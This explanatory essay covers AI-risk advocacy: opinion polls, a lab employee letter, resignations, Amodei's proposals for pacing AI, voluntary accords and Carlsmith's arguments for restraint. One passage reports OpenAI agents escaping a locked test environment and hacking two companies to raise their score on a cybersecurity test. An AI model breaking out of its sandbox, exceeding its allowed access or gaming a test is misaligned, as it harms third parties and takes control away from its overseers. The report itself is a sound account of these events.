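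Masley belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He gives several reasons not to use such claims, even for a good cause. People worried about AI are already asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they need a reputation for being right about simple things. False claims would also attract supporters who don't check facts, and would encourage everyone else with strong beliefs about the future to cheat too. He says that he knows of no AI safety group that spreads the water claims, and that nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them.

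One sympathetic reader of Masley's post wrote that it is hard to show that effective altruists' care with facts helps them in public debate, since critics make up stories about them anyway. But the same reader said that their record of honesty was a reason to trust them more. Those who defend the coalition can accept Masley's rule, since they can work with people who worry about water without repeating a bad number.

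Masley has less support for his claim that residents would usually allow data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits. Brookings notes that estimates of the environmental effects vary greatly because companies keep the necessary data private. Some complaints are also well founded. Near SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, people who already had a high risk of cancer objected to the gas turbines that powered it. The votes in Clarksville and Harwood slightly support Masley's claim, since residents let projects continue after hearing from both sides. But those residents had also seen construction begin and heard from officials who wanted the money.

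A harder case is a campaigner who never repeats a weak statistic but stays quiet when allies do. Correcting the allies in public could split the coalition, but saying nothing lets the campaign benefit from a claim the campaigner thinks is false. A reasonable compromise is to correct the figure privately, leave it out of shared leaflets and answer truthfully when asked.

Openness about motives also has a practical advantage. If a developer agrees to recycle its cooling water and build its own power plant, campaigners who said from the start that the models were their main worry can accept the improvements and keep asking how the company plans to control those models. Campaigners who had talked only about water and utility bills would have to give up or invent a new objection.

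## Frontier AI: changing the minds of the public, staff and leaders

People who fear advanced AI can also try to persuade others publicly that it is dangerous. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 1,000 people signed it, including well-known technology leaders, but no leading developer paused.

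By the fall of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all said they favored pacing AI development. American law has changed much less than their opinions, and most of the new safeguards are promises that a company can take back.

### Has the public become more worried?

A question that pollsters repeat in the same words is the best guide to whether opinion has changed. In April 2023, soon after the letter, the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth." YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and a survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* used nearly the same wording a year later:

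| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

A sample of 1,110 has a margin of error of about three points, so the ten-point fall was probably real. AI models improved a great deal in those 20 months, which suggests the alarm of early 2023 wore off.

Concern has since risen again, mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 2026 poll followed a summer of alarming news about AI, so this rise could fade as well.

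Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked a broader question, about AI in daily life. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% that year to 52% in June 2026, according to its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on 3,488 people. Among those aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years. Concern kept rising among adults under 30, 55% of whom are now more concerned than excited. Much of the concern is about work, and 71% of all adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

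Human extinction ranks low among Americans' fears about AI. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

In spring 2026, AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time. AI's harm to the political process ranked third and its harm to the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give officials more power over AI.

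People who fear AI do not necessarily vote on that fear. The clearest sign that AI can decide votes is the revolt against data centers, but that was mostly about other harms. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a 2026 voter poll for The Argument, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a more important issue for the public.

### Pause, slow down or beat China

Two polls from the same week in September 2026 give different impressions of what Americans want. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico and found that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

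The answer choices probably explain much of the difference. Someone who would like slower progress has to pick "pause" when the only alternative is to carry on as before. The wording matters too. In 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but the question mentioned that 1,000 technology leaders had called for one.

A politician could therefore claim majority support for either slowing AI or winning the race with China. Respondents had to choose between the two in few of the polls.

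Views of AI's risks now also differ by party. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Clearer Thinking asked about 16 separate worries and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Both results can be right if Republicans share most of the everyday worries but are less likely to call the risks very serious.

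### Do warnings change minds?

Experiments can show which arguments persuade people, while polls cannot, because so much else happens between one poll and the next. There are few experiments on AI risk, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, published three in 2025 with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today, or as beneficial. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias.

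This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from real problems. But participants gave their opinions soon after reading a headline, so the experiments are weak evidence of what they would think a month later. The fall in concern between 2023 and 2024 suggests that the effect of a single burst of warnings will not last.

### The letter from inside the laboratories

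Employees have more direct influence than voters because companies need them to build the models. They had a new reason to worry on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training.

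A week later, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). The count soon reached 1,324, and Willison (2026) noted that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

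The open letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many could agree. Signing was also fairly safe, since OpenAI itself endorsed the effort. Its statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI.

Still, the letter made it easier for executives to say the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used its central phrase six weeks later when he called for slower progress. In 2023 the demand for a pause had come largely from outside the leading companies, and their leaders could dismiss it as coming from people who did not understand the work, but they could not say that about their own chief scientists.

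### Leaving or staying

Some employees went further and resigned. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns "have gone mainstream" since then. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken." Digital Market Reports wrote that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to.

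On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

The first argument for leaving is that each researcher who goes takes away skills the company needs, while a well-known researcher who stays lends it respectability. Former employees can also speak more freely, and people tend to believe someone who has given up a valuable job. Those who leave can keep working on safety elsewhere. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about these questions in a personal capacity, notes that a company or person who drops out of the race can still provide safety research that everyone can use.

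The case for staying is that only worried employees will listen to Bengio, and if they all leave, the companies will go on building the same models with people who care less about the danger. Insiders can also object before a model is trained, while outsiders usually learn about it afterward. Insiders can speak publicly too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk.

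An example with invented numbers shows why the effect of leaving depends on a person's job. Suppose a company has 850 researchers making its models more capable and 150 working on safety. All 150 safety researchers want to put safety first, and so do 50 of the capability researchers. If all 200 leave, the company loses its whole safety team and about 6% of its capability researchers. If only the 50 leave, it loses the same 6% but keeps the safety team.

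Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for people who make models more capable and would be hard to replace, and least convincing for safety researchers who influence what the company does. It is more convincing for members of a safety team that executives ignore, because the team's main effect may be to reassure the public.

Resignations may also matter less each year. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If AI takes over more of the research, a company will need fewer people, and those who remain will have less leverage from withholding their work.

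### How to talk to researchers

Most researchers will not resign because a stranger tells them to. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, advises campaigners not to treat AI researchers as enemies. A researcher accused of hastening the apocalypse will probably reply "leave me alone" and then dismiss the next person who raises the subject. Byrnes would start from what the researcher already believes and patiently offer good arguments, as a teacher would. Campaigners can be blunter with people who already accept that the danger is serious.

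The agreement on mirror bacteria came about in much this way. The people who raised the alarm worked through the evidence with scientists who had hoped to build the bacteria. AI researchers have far more pay and interesting work to lose by agreeing, so patient discussion may not be enough to persuade them.

Some campaigners think there is no time for a conciliatory approach. One had avoided calling for bans so as not to antagonize the industry, but gave this up after concluding that very powerful AI would probably arrive around 2030 instead of 2040. Conciliation and confrontation can also help each other. A company's staff may find it easier to ask for moderate changes when outsiders are demanding drastic ones, but only if they do not feel that the outsiders' anger is aimed at them.

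### Amodei changes his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought the idea "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own coherently, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

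This is a fair explanation of what a delay is for, though it is convenient for a company that spent the intervening years racing. Even in 2023, governments could have used a delay to write rules and train inspectors.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had started to speed up the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the July break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

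Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. In the meantime, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

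Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI on similar terms. Musk wrote only "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

Critics asked why the leading company should set the speed for everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. The biologists who warned against mirror cells were giving up work they had wanted to do. Amodei's interests are harder to judge, because a limit on everyone's speed would cost Anthropic some revenue but could also protect its lead.

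### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes them as follows:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
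- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The most unusual idea is the waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. If each model can build a better one immediately, progress may become too fast for people to follow. The delay gives researchers time to study each model first, and a government agency could extend the wait.

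Amodei also said that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety research. This 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to require, so Anthropic's example is better evidence of a company's willingness to wait than of how well the full rule would work.

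Objections came from both directions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had explained how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thought the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Representative Greg Casar instead called for a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, which would permanently ban AI "too powerful for humans to control."

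The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Anthropic's strategy. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top," in which rivals copy a successful company's good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says this almost always gets those companies interested. thezvi likes this but points out that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Copying the best company's safety practices does not make up for the extra speed if even those practices are inadequate.

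On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signers by November 24. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Amodei's second essay came out 12 days after the statement, but the timing doesn't prove that the statement influenced it. Training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before the statement came out.

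### Trump and the White House accord

President Trump's view matters more than any executive's, because a federal law would need his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. On September 14, 2026, he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. According to Alberto, Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins." China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

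Two weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not name an auditor or specify how to test a model, and the companies will develop the standards themselves.

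In October Trump created a task force on the subject. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported. His tone has changed since September, but he still opposes the kind of law that Amodei and the Center for AI Safety's signers would need.

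### Promises and rules

The measures of the past two years differ greatly in how much force they have:

| Measure | Force |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | law: large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| US order on access to models before release, June 2026 | voluntary on paper |
| White House accord, September 2026 | voluntary |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | company promises |
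| Anthropic's 14-day rule and training delay | company decisions |
| Amodei's five principles, and the Sanders-Casar ban | proposals |

The June order shows that voluntary and binding rules can be hard to tell apart. It set up a framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

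This is the strongest restraint any American authority has placed on frontier models. It came from officials using a power they already had, not from public opinion. They could use that power again for safety, or to punish a company they disliked. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Company promises can disappear as easily as grant rules. Anthropic once committed to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026, nine months before it delayed its next model. The delay shows the company is still willing to wait. But outsiders used to know in advance when Anthropic would stop, and now the company decides each time. Outside evaluators can report whether it follows its own rules, but they can't stop it from changing them.

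Amodei defends voluntary steps on the grounds that laws take too long. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The recombinant DNA case partly supports him. Scientists agreed on their first rules within months, but the agreement was already weakening when NIH backed it with its funding.

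### Carlsmith's case for restraint

A campaign for slower AI could succeed and still do harm, so its supporters need to know when a delay is worth having. Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that making AI safe takes time. If each new model arrives before researchers know how to control it, they will eventually fail to control one. He says that anyone who admits this could happen but still rejects every form of restraint has a plan "to die" if it does.

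He also disputes the idea that rivals are bound to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, using invented numbers:

| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Your country builds superintelligence first | 50% |
| The rival builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the rival rushes, your country does better to rush too, because the risk is lower and it would rather win. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning is unlikely to be worth that. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does, much as in Katja Grace's simpler game, and game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two countries can get stuck in the bad outcome just because each expects the other to rush.

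The outcome again depends on what leaders believe, so persuasion matters more here than it would in a true prisoner's dilemma, where even a frightened leader would keep going.

If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes, delaying it would also mean that some people die whom it could have saved. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith assumes that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1%. He calculates that even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher one to people who care mainly about those alive now.

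He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, in a 2026 analysis that counts only people alive today, generally favors a shorter delay, of a few years at most. Both agree that how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it is at the start, so a pause without progress on safety gains nothing, even if the danger is enormous.

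### Would a delay help less careful developers?

The most common objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will take the lead. Amodei says that the best American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic's six-week delay uses up between 12% and 23% of its lead over Chinese companies, and could let another American company overtake it.

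Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead," and it gains only as much time as the lead allows. A national law would solve the problem among American companies by making them all slow down together. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He compares national laws on AI to the rules for aircraft and nuclear plants, where a regulator can demand proof of safety without building anything itself.

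China is a harder case. Governments could watch for large data centers and control the supply of chips, but methods are much more difficult to control. Carlsmith cites one estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match a leader who had stopped. With a hundredth of the power, it would need about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments, but AI that does its own research could speed it up again.

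For this reason, Carlsmith's best guess is that an international agreement on computing would hold for a few years, and he doubts that it could last for decades. Stopping secret research everywhere would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. His greatest worry about restraint is that governments might put all advanced AI under one project or one dominant country, which could then abuse its power. He also criticizes people in AI safety for dismissing too quickly the danger that democracies would fall behind dictatorships.

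Inspection would create another problem between rivals. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to reveal its methods to an international body with Chinese members. The United States would expect those methods to leak, which would help any secret Chinese project and shorten the delay that the agreement could achieve.

### Chips waiting for the end of a pause

During a pause on training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, companies can use all the new chips and methods at once. AI researchers call this build-up an overhang, and critics say a pause would replace gradual progress with a dangerous jump.

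Suppose the number of chips available for training doubles every year (an invented figure) and methods keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cites. After a two-year pause, companies would have four times as many chips, and better methods would get eight times as much useful work from each. The first new model could use 32 times as much effective computing power as the last one. Without a pause, companies would have reached the same point through several models, and people could have learned from the mistakes of each.

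The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips while they could not use them for training. They might also use the chips to serve customers, though they could switch many back to training later. The objection is strongest against a total halt that ends on a fixed date, like the one in the 2023 letter, although not much would have built up in six months.

A rule that lets developers take each step only after showing that the last one is safe avoids most of the problem, because companies never get to use all the saved-up power at once. Carlsmith prefers this approach to a single pause, and Amodei's waiting period and safety thresholds are based on similar reasoning. But someone has to decide when a model is safe enough, and the rule has to keep working for as long as companies can build stronger models.
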